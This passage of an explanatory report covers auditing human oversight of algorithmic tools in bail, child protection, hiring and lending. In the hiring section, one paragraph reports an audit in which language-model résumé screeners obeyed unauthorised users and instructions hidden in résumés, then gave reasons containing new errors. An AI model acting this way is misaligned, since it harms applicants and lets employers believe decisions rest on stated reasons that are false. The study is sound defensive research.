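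A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally produced something close to a seeded test. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. A tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, although a worker could close such a case with a supervisor's approval. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, which made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports.

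Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, compared with 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They also noticed many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

This is good evidence that the workers were not simply following the score. It does not give a catch rate like the lender's 38%, because a case with a wrong label might still have deserved an investigation. The workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They could hear the caller and look up the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, and say that a randomised field trial of wrong scores on real families would be unethical.

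### Whether the decisions got better

A recommendation can change decisions without improving them. To measure improvement, the lender needs to know how often officers made mistakes with and without the recommendation. But the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

Random assignment avoids much of the problem. The lender could randomly show or hide the recommendation on a full year's 10,000 files, then wait for the loans to end.

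| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved | 3,550 | 3,540 |
| Approved and defaulted | 300 | 165 |
| Approved and repaid | 3,250 | 3,375 |

Showing officers the recommendation prevented 135 bad loans. The lender cannot count the good applicants it refused in either group, but the random draw makes the groups alike, so each should contain about the same number of people who would repay. When officers saw the recommendation, they lent to 125 more of these people, so they wrongly refused about 125 fewer. Together, that is 260 fewer mistakes, or 5.2% of files, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, in general, such a trial is enough to estimate the difference in error rates even though neither rate is known.

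The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects repayment only through the decision. If officers who saw a low score also charged more interest, some borrowers might default because of the higher payments. The calculation also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a lender may lose far more from a default than from rejecting someone who would have repaid.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's error rate. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when the court could see the score. But over the whole trial, the rate of new criminal activity did not differ significantly, at 28% when the score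 was available and 27% when it was not. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score was poor at telling risky people from safe ones. They also suggest that bail itself had little effect, because they estimate that it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect recommendation could have improved these outcomes very little.

A trial in child protection had a very different result. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised 4,681 reported families. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate, and for some families they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

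The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since investigations of children with high scores did not increase. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved the teams from searching through family history, so they paid more attention to what had changed in the family. An auditor who measured only agreement with the score could have concluded that the tool had little effect. In a show-or-hide trial, it is therefore worth comparing which cases people choose and what happens afterwards, as well as how often they follow the tool.

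More disagreement is not necessarily better either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that in a later version of the study, the judges who did better were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

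Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too much. That is a fair summary of the evidence on judges. But judges work in public and are used to exercising their own judgement, so the finding is only weak evidence that a loan officer who spends 90 seconds on a file doesn't rely too much on such a tool.

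None of these field studies tested a current language model as the adviser. Grimon and Mills updated their paper in February 2026, but their tool uses a form of logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Wang and Baiocchi mention recent trials in which language models helped clinicians with diagnosis, but their own framework covers only tools that give a single recommended decision. A model that also writes a fluent explanation might persuade people more than a bare score does, or might make its mistakes easier to spot. An organisation that uses such a model should run its own trial, hiding the explanation whenever it hides the recommendation.

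### Who gains and who loses

An average effect can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a third of the applicants in the lender's trial of 600 recommended declines are self-employed.

| Approval rate | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 40% | 5% | −35 points |
| Salaried | 20% | 5% | −15 points |

Without the tool's recommendation, officers would have approved self-employed applicants at twice the rate of salaried ones. Treatment still looks equal in the log because officers override the tool equally often for both groups. Officers may assess irregular income more accurately than the tool does, or they may be too generous about it. Repayment data would help settle this. Either way, self-employed applicants lose more of the approvals they would otherwise have had.

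People may also follow the same recommendation more readily for one group than for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of Kentucky by Albright, which found that the racial gap in jailing grew after the reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and judges overrode them more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Findings about groups are less certain than overall results because each group is smaller. In the early Dane County data, Imai and colleagues saw signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women, who made up about a fifth of the cases, and stricter for higher-risk men, but called this evidence only suggestive. Grimon and Mills found that the tool roughly halved differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children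 were Black. An auditor should choose the groups before looking at the results, because searching twenty groups will usually turn up a striking difference by chance.

### How a recommendation changes the risks people will take

A recommendation may change a decision without changing what the officer believes about the applicant, because it can alter what a mistake costs the officer. Suppose an officer counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a cost of *r*, and approving someone who defaults as a cost of *d*. The officer does best to approve whenever the chance of default is no more than

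*r* ÷ (*r* + *d*).

If *r* is 1 and *d* is 4, the limit is 20%.

Now suppose the tool recommends declining. If the officer approves and the borrower defaults, a manager will ask why the officer ignored the warning. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, represent this as an extra cost, *x*, for being wrong against the tool's advice. The limit becomes

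*r* ÷ (*r* + *d* + *x*).

With *x* at 5, the chance of default above which the officer declines falls to 10%. An officer who puts an applicant's chance of default at 15% would approve the loan without the recommendation and decline it with one, even if the recommendation contained no new information.

The opposite can happen when the tool recommends approval. In Albright's model, a mistake hurts the decision-maker less if they were following a recommendation, because others share the blame. If sharing the blame reduces *d* from 4 to 2, the limit rises to 33%, and the officer approves people they would otherwise have rejected as too risky.

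Kentucky provides some evidence for this explanation. Judges could hear the risk levels before the law, so the recommendation gave them little new information. Albright also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for obviously low-risk people, who faced minor charges and had none of the tool's risk factors. Reduced blame would explain this, but some judges may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted.

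Evidence from elections also suggests that exposure to blame affects whether people follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) reports that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

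McLaughlin and Spiess show that when disagreeing with a recommendation carries an extra penalty, giving one can lead to worse decisions than giving none, because people stop acting on what they alone know. They suggest withholding the recommendation where the tool's prediction is least certain. Training the officer to read scores better would not help much here, because the officer already understands the risk and is avoiding blame.

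A lender can look for this effect by having each officer in its show-or-hide trial write down the applicant's chance of default before deciding. If the estimates are about the same whether or not officers see the recommendation, but the decisions differ, the recommendation has probably changed how much risk they will accept. If the estimates differ too, it has changed their view of the applicant, either by informing them or by pulling their judgement towards the score. The lender should keep individual estimates from line managers, because officers who expect a manager to read them may write down whatever number justifies following the tool.

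## Auditing hiring

A hiring audit covers every stage that can eliminate applicants. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into designing the job, finding candidates, screening them, interviewing them and making an offer. The table shows what an auditor should check at each stage. It lists advertising separately because an outside platform usually controls who sees an advert.

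| Stage | What to request | What to measure | What would suggest an authority shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the job | The manager's original request, any AI draft, the final criteria | Share of criteria that first appeared in the AI draft | Nobody can explain a criterion that eliminates people |
| Advertising | Targeting settings and the platform's delivery report | Who saw the advert, compared with the audience the employer chose | The audience is skewed in a way nobody chose |
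| Searching for candidates | Search logs and lists of recommended candidates | Share of contacted people who came from the list | Recruiters contact the top of the list and rarely search |
| Screening | Every application's status history, all cut-offs and automatic rules | Share of rejected applicants whose application nobody opened | Most rejected applications were never open on anyone's screen |
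| Interviewing | Recordings, transcripts, AI summaries, scorecards | How often the decision-maker opened a recording or transcript | Managers decide from summaries nobody has checked |
| Offer | Finalists' scores, minimum-score rules | How often the top scorer gets the offer, with scores shown and hidden | Managers choose differently when they cannot see the scores |

The auditor should also ask recruiters which tools they use on their own initiative. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she asks ChatGPT to rate, as a percentage, how closely a résumé matches a job, and called the answer "a helpful tip". An employer's list of approved software may well omit this use of ChatGPT.

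### Criteria, adverts and searches

Software can influence a hiring decision before anyone has applied. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals in late 2025, and most insisted that they alone controlled their decisions. One director of recruitment said his team did not use AI for "real decisions in hiring", but the team has Google's Gemini transcribe the conversation where a manager describes the job, then generate the interview questions and scoring guides. He said the team didn't have to do "too much beyond that".

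All the interviewees already used generative AI, and only 41 of the 560 people the researchers approached on LinkedIn showed interest. The interviews are good evidence that recruiters can overlook this kind of influence, but not of how many do.

The auditor compares the manager's request with the final criteria to trace where each one came from. Suppose a manager asked for a payroll clerk who knows the company's software. The scoring guide has ten criteria, and seven, including "thrives in ambiguity", first appeared in the model's draft. The manager may have read all seven and agreed, but the auditor should still ask why each one matters for the job and count the applicants it eliminated.

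An employer placing a job advert chooses an audience, such as all adults within thirty miles, but the platform's software usually selects which of those people see the advert. It may favour people who are predicted to click. If women make up half of the chosen audience but 20% of the viewers, the platform has narrowed the pool without any decision by the employer. The auditor has to find this in the delivery report, because people who never saw the advert do not appear in the applicant database.

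Recruiters also look for people who have not applied, but they don't see most of them either. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. For each job, they view about 106 CVs and contact 23 people on average. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can skip.

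The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. For each group of candidates, it divides women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the recommended list, had recruiters contacted it unchanged | 0.70 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.85 |
| Of these, people from the list | 0.79 |
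| Of these, people from the recruiters' own later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list clearly did not just contact the names at the top, or the ratio for people from the list would have been close to 0.70. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest result. That conclusion is less certain, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, often by industry or apparent difficulty. The top of the list was already slightly more balanced on those jobs (0.710) than on all jobs (0.699), so the jobs probably differed. The main ratios also compare women and men across all available CVs, not just those of people qualified for the job, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired.

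When recruiters searched without the list, the ratio was 0.69 among the CVs they viewed and 0.81 among the people they contacted. Recruiters chose more evenly once they were looking at candidates, but they could not choose women whose CVs were never shown to them.

### Applicants nobody sees

In screening, the auditor should first establish how many rejected applicants nobody looked at. At the invented employer with 1,000 applications, nobody looked at 900 of the 995 who were rejected. Counting them is more reliable than asking the employer, which would have said that it did not reject applicants without human review. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said this.

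Some recruiters knowingly accept an AI's decisions with little or no checking. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed sees no need to double-check the candidates her AI filter removes, because she trusts it. Another sends the 15% of candidates that an AI agent approves to interview "almost blindly". She still feels in control, because she is responsible and the agent does only what she tells it. She does control the instructions, but she cannot know how well the agent follows them unless somebody reads some of the applications it rejected.

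The best test is to read a random sample of the unopened applications. The invented employer had three causes of unread rejections, so the auditor draws 50 applications for each cause and mixes in 50 that the recruiter opened. Experienced recruiters then read all 200 without seeing the scores or knowing which group an application came from. If they reject most of the people the manager chose to interview, their standards differ from the manager's, and the auditor has to resolve that difference first. At five minutes per application, the reading takes about 17 hours.

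| Cause of rejection | Unopened applications | Worth an interview, out of 50 read | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career-gap question | 150 | 6 | 18 |
| Score below 60 | 420 | 1 | 8 |
| Vacancy closed | 330 | 5 | 33 |

The employer rejected an estimated 59 good applicants without reading their applications, because of a tick-box or their place in a queue. The samples are small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 90. The employer interviewed 20 people and hired five. Those five may still have been the best of everyone who applied, so the employer may have lost little, but the rejected applicants lost their chance at the job.

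The sample supports what the map suggested, that the career-gap question does more harm than the score cut-off.

The auditor should also count people who abandon their applications. If a third of applicants leave when the software prompts them to record a video, that step eliminates more people than many interviews do, but the employer's rejection figures will not include them.

### What a language model's output settles

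Many screening tools now use a language model to read résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited four openly downloadable models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. They started with a résumé that met every requirement of a job, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones. They asked for each judgement in six forms, which they call interfaces: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

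Asking for a score instead of a decision made a large difference. For a software engineering job, one model, MiniMax-M3, gave the complete résumé an average score of 72. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. When it had to answer "shortlist" or "reject", the model shortlisted every version every time. A recruiter who saw only that answer would not have known when qualifications were missing.

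When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them usually picked the weaker résumé if it came second. An auditor can easily check for this order effect by running the same pairs in both orders.

Roy and colleagues point out that a model's authority depends on both its interface and what the employer does with its output. A model that only fills in a checklist therefore does not necessarily have less authority than one that answers "reject".

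| Model's output | What happens next | Who settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject" | A recruiter assesses the résumé before seeing the output, and then decides | Probably the recruiter |
| A score of 58 | Software rejects everyone below 60 | The model and whoever chose 60 |
| "SQL experience: absent" | Software rejects anyone without a required skill | The model and whoever required the skill |

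The checklist is the most informative of these outputs and gives a recruiter something specific to verify, but nobody verifies it if a rule acts on it automatically. The models were also unreliable at this task. They detected between 26% and 87% of the missing required qualifications, depending on the model.

A cut-off score can mean something different after the vendor changes the model. Roy and colleagues worked out which cut-off best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject, and it ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer that keeps its cut-off at 60 after such a change is applying a different rule. The auditor should ask for the dates of model updates as well as the history of the cut-off.

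A language model that obeys the wrong person can also shift real authority over hiring to a junior colleague or to the applicant. In one test, a user without permission asked the models to waive a requirement and shortlist the candidate. They complied about 65% of the time when their instructions did not specify who could change the rules, and about 6% of the time when the instructions did. Three of the four models also frequently followed commands that an applicant had hidden in a résumé. Marking the résumé text as untrusted greatly reduced this in some models, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying.

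The employer's records may not show that a forbidden request reversed a decision. In all 93 cases where this happened, the model's stated reasons contained a new error or contradiction. For instance, the model might record a missing qualification as met. The employer should log a waiver separately from a finding that the applicant is qualified, and should enforce permissions in the software around the model.

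Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of caste-associated surnames, but some individual scores differed sharply. On one résumé with two qualifications missing, a model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. With a cut-off of 60, only Duraisamy would go forward. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, so the examples don't prove bias, but they are a reason for employers to test a tool on their own jobs. The audit involved no recruiters, so it cannot show how people would have used the outputs.

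### When recruiters see biased advice

Two large experiments tested whether people correct biased recommendations, and at first sight their results conflict.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 choices by 528 people recruited online in the US. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and one was unqualified. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, so they could control the bias.

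For well-paid jobs, participants without advice chose mostly white candidates about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the advice recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even participants who rated the advice as poor moved substantially towards it in some conditions. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the other experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone, with a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier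 done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

They followed the advice far less than Wilson's participants did. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the system. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the discriminatory one could lead them to discriminate.

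The biased advice still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they favoured men.

Advice that changes few decisions can still reverse which group is favoured if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times and pick the woman 520 times. If they then receive advice that favours the man in every pair, and it changes one decision in twenty, they will pick the woman 470 times. The advice has turned a small advantage for women into a disadvantage, even though recruiters rejected it in 47% of cases and would appear independent in the log. An auditor who finds a high override rate should therefore still compare outcomes for each group with and without the recommendation.

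The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why one group followed the advice so much more closely. A likely reason is that Wilson and colleagues made the four qualified candidates equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. The researchers also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the 90% does not show that people would accept an unsuitable applicant on a system's recommendation. But real shortlists contain many near-ties, and an auditor looking for a score's influence should start with those.

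It is unclear whether training helps. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The professionals in the European study asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, though few employers could give them that feedback about rejected candidates.

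### Interviews and offers

An AI system can conduct an interview without deciding who gets the job. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this arrangement with 70,000 applicants for real jobs. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines. After an initial screen, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions.

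Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse.

People made the final decision throughout, but changing who gathered the information changed how many applicants got jobs. This does not necessarily mean that authority shifted. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, so they do not seem to have approved applicants without scrutiny. The experiment provides no evidence about applicants who failed the initial screen, and its results may not apply to senior posts.

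There is more cause for concern when a manager reads only a summary. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he uses an AI tool to summarise each candidate's answers and passes the summaries to the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. A manager who doesn't read it is choosing between candidates based on a model's accounts of them.

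To test the summaries, the auditor can take 50 past interviews and have one experienced manager decide from the recording and another from the summary. Two managers will sometimes disagree even when they use the same material, so a third should also decide from the recording. If the two who used recordings disagree on five candidates, and each disagrees with the manager who used summaries on about fifteen, the summaries are probably changing decisions. Someone should then go through the differences to see what the summaries left out.

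By the offer stage, each vacancy has few candidates left, so the auditor has to pool many vacancies. If 80 vacancies had four finalists each, managers choosing at random would pick the top scorer about 20 times. If managers actually picked the top scorer 60 times, it may simply be because the scores are good. A trial that showed managers the scores for some future vacancies and hid them for others would test this. The auditor should also check whether the employer sets a minimum score for an offer.

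Less reliance on software does not always make hiring better. Several recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study had stopped trusting résumés that seemed too polished, and relied instead on instinct and "vibe checks". One took bold type as a sign that AI had written the résumé. These recruiters had real authority, but an applicant could miss out on a job because of formatting. The auditor should ask for reasons whether a person or software rejects an applicant.

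### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools every year and publish a summary. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group and divides it by the highest group's rate. If 60 of 500 men and 48 of 500 women pass a screening, the rates are 12% and 9.6%, and the ratio for women is 0.8.

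The ratio is useful, but it does not show who made the selection. It would be 0.8 whether software rejected everyone below a cut-off or recruiters read all 1,000 applications and reached the same results themselves. A tool can have a perfect ratio of 1 and still decide every case. The required calculation also leaves out age and disability.

The law is also weak because it requires an audit only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are deciding can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Researchers who searched employers' websites after enforcement began found few published audits, but could not tell which of the other employers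 were breaking the law and which had no covered tool. The state comptroller later called the city's enforcement ineffective.

An employer should find out who makes hiring decisions before determining whether the law applies. It can then calculate selection rates at each stage, and separately for applicants whose applications no person reviewed.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US court is now considering whether employers have handed part of hiring over to a vendor's software. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is suing Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the company's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

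Workday does not hire the applicants, so Mobley needed a legal basis for holding it responsible. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Mobley did not have to prove this at that stage.

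In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for that provisional approval a "low bar". The court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday has said about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period. That figure may include applications that recruiters rejected by hand using the system, as well as those rejected by AI.

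In June 2026, a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed Mobley's request for nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday said that the three features at issue came from two different companies, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored the people in the group.

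Employers can configure the software differently, so the same match score can have real authority at one company and none at another. This makes it harder to treat millions of applicants alike. But some employers may have configured the software to make decisions, so these differences do not show that employers made all of them.

Workday claims that nobody has shown its AI scored these applicants. It is hard to check whether it did, because a rejected applicant cannot see which features an employer had switched on, and after six years the employer may not know either. An employer that uses such a tool should therefore record in its decision log which features were switched on and where each application stood in the list.

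## Auditing lending

Unlike most employers, lenders usually write down which cases a person should review. They set the scores at which their software approves an application, declines it or refers it to an officer, and these settings largely determine how much the officers can decide. US bank supervisors have published guidance since at least 1997 on counting the cases in which staff override a credit score, so auditors can use its definitions.

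### The credit workflow

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. Its handbook for examiners, *Credit Card Lending* (2021), describes several ways a bank can use a score. Some banks approve or reject every application by score alone. Most large retail lenders automatically approve high scores and decline low ones, and send borderline cases (the "gray zone") to an underwriter. Small banks with few applications tend to treat the score as one input into a human judgement. A bank may also use scores to decide whether a senior or junior underwriter reviews an application, or to set the price and credit limit.

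Rules can decide a case before the score does. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) notes that automated systems may consider a past bankruptcy separately from the score. The manual also says that underwriting may begin when a lender removes people from a mailing list for card offers. If those people never apply, approval rates won't include them, so the auditor should ask for the exclusion criteria as well as the cut-offs.

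The referral rule limits which applications people can decide. Suppose the invented lender's software approved the 18,000 applicants who scored 700 or more, declined the 12,000 who scored below 560, and referred the 10,000 in between to officers. The officers could change the result for at most those 10,000 applicants, however independent they were.

Suppose the lender narrows the band so that officers see only the 4,000 applications closest to the threshold of 620. If 200 of the officers' 220 overrides were in that group, the override rate rises from 2.2% to 5%. The officers look more independent, although they can no longer overrule the system on the other 6,000 applications. An auditor should therefore ask for every past version of the referral rule and the number of applications each version referred.

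The choice of which applicants to refer also determines how officers can change the software's decisions. If a lender refers only applicants whom the software would have approved, its officers can reverse approvals but not denials. If it refers only those the software would have declined, they can reverse only denials.

Approval leaves the price and the credit limit undecided. An applicant who asks for a $10,000 limit and gets $500 has received little of what she wanted, even if an officer approved her. If the software set the limit and the officer could not raise it, the officer decided only a small part of the case. The log should record the amount and terms the applicant asked for, what the lender offered, and who could have changed the offer.

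### How supervisors count overrides

Supervisors distinguish two kinds of override. A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one who scored at or above it. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin to national banks, gives a formula for each:

low-side rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

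high-side rate = declines above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off.

Both denominators include people whom no officer reviewed, so these rates are lower than the share of reviewed recommendations that officers overrode.

A referral band makes overrides harder to count. The OCC found that some banks with a band, such as scores of 190 to 210, left everyone inside it out of their override figures. It called this inappropriate and recommended using the upper end of the band as the cut-off. The table applies each method to the invented lender, whose officers approved 7,080 of the 10,000 applicants they saw.

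| Method | High-side rate | Low-side rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewed recommendations, threshold 620 | 70 of 7,000, or 1% | 150 of 3,000, or 5% |
| All applicants, cut-off 620 | 70 of 25,000, or 0.3% | 150 of 15,000, or 1% |
| Referral band left out | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants, cut-off at the top of the band (700) | 0 of 18,000 | 7,080 of 22,000, or 32% |

The same decisions can produce a low-side override rate from 0 to 32%, depending on how it is calculated. The 32% is the share of applicants below the automatic-approval score who got a loan through an officer. The tool had recommended most of those approvals, so this figure doesn't measure disagreement with it. A bank that reports an override rate should say which method it used.

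Supervisors worry mainly about too many overrides. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its credit card manual, equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score. Colorado's rules reflect the opposite concern, and count decisions against the tool as evidence of human judgement. Both concerns are reasonable. The supervisors are protecting the bank from losses on loans its model would have refused, and they assume somebody has checked the model.

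The FDIC also lists an extremely low volume of exceptions to policy as a warning sign, because the lending policy may be too vague for anything to count as an exception. It does not mention officers who have stopped checking, but an auditor has reason to look for them as well as for a vague policy.

These manuals set no numerical limit on overrides. The 1997 bulletin refers banks to the override level in the model vendor's documentation and tells them to set their own maximum. *Question & Answer*, on the trade website BankersOnline, repeats "word on the street" that examiners look harder at lenders with more than 10% overrides, but warns that this figure is not in the written procedures.

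A bank's cap on overrides can shift authority away from its loan officers. Suppose the invented lender allows low-side overrides for at most 1% of applicants below the cut-off, or 150 of 15,000. Its officers made 150 such overrides, although in blind review they would have approved 800 of these applicants. An auditor who did not know about the cap might blame automation bias, when the officers had no overrides left. The cap could also help explain why overrides fell from 120 in the first quarter to 12 in the last. Before testing for automation bias, the auditor should ask whether there is a cap and what happens to an officer who reaches it.

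### Reasons, later defaults and fair treatment

Banks also record why staff overrode a score. The OCC uses three categories:

- Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has set for certain applications.
- Informational overrides use facts the model did not have, such as large deposits at the bank.
- Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling".

Only the last two involve an officer's judgement. Suppose 60 of the lender's 150 low-side overrides followed a rule to approve existing mortgage customers who score above 600. Management decided those 60, and the officers decided the other 90.

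The next step is to compare how low-side overrides performed with how loans that only just passed did, as the OCC suggests. In theory, overrides just below the cut-off should do better, because somebody had a reason to pick them, but the OCC warns in its handbook that loans below the cut-off often do worse.

Small numbers make this comparison difficult. If 9 of the lender's 150 low-side loans default, the rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 11%. If marginal passes default at a rate of 8%, the officers may have chosen better than the score did, but the difference would not prove it. The lender also has to wait for the evidence, since the 1997 bulletin says that borrowers' creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. High-side overrides produce no default data because the lender made no loan.

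Overrides can also hide discrimination. Examiners following the 1997 bulletin might compare applicants whom staff approved despite a low score with applicants from a legally protected group who had similar scores and were declined. They might also start with applicants from a protected group whom staff declined despite a passing score. In both cases, they ask whether the declined applicants were as well qualified as the approved ones.

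For example, two applicants score 612, and both have banked with the lender for ten years. The tool recommends declining both. An officer approves one, giving "long relationship" as the reason, and declines the other. The reason looks sound in the first file but suspicious when compared with the second. Reason codes alone would not reveal the problem, because the officer only had to enter a reason for overriding the tool.

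The bulletin also warns that staff may treat applicants unequally before scoring, such as by coaching one applicant to improve an application but not another, or by describing credit information subjectively when they enter it. An auditor should compare both overrides and edits to applicants' data by group, because some edits may be disguised overrides.

### Whether the stated reasons settled the case

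US lenders must explain a refusal in an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it declines, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

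If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that hurt the score, and state that the agency did not make the decision. A European lender could hardly rely on that last statement after the SCHUFA ruling.

The commentary on Regulation B also makes the source of the reasons depend on the stage at which the applicant failed.

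| How the refusal happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The software declined the applicant on the score | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the score and an officer declined | The factors the officer reviewed |
| The score fell in a gray band and an officer then declined | Both the score and the officer's review |

A lender therefore has to know what decided a case before it can write an accurate notice. Regulation B has a gap for prices and credit limits, because a lender that makes a counteroffer does not have to give reasons if the applicant accepts it. The applicant who accepted the $500 limit may never learn from a notice why she did not get more.

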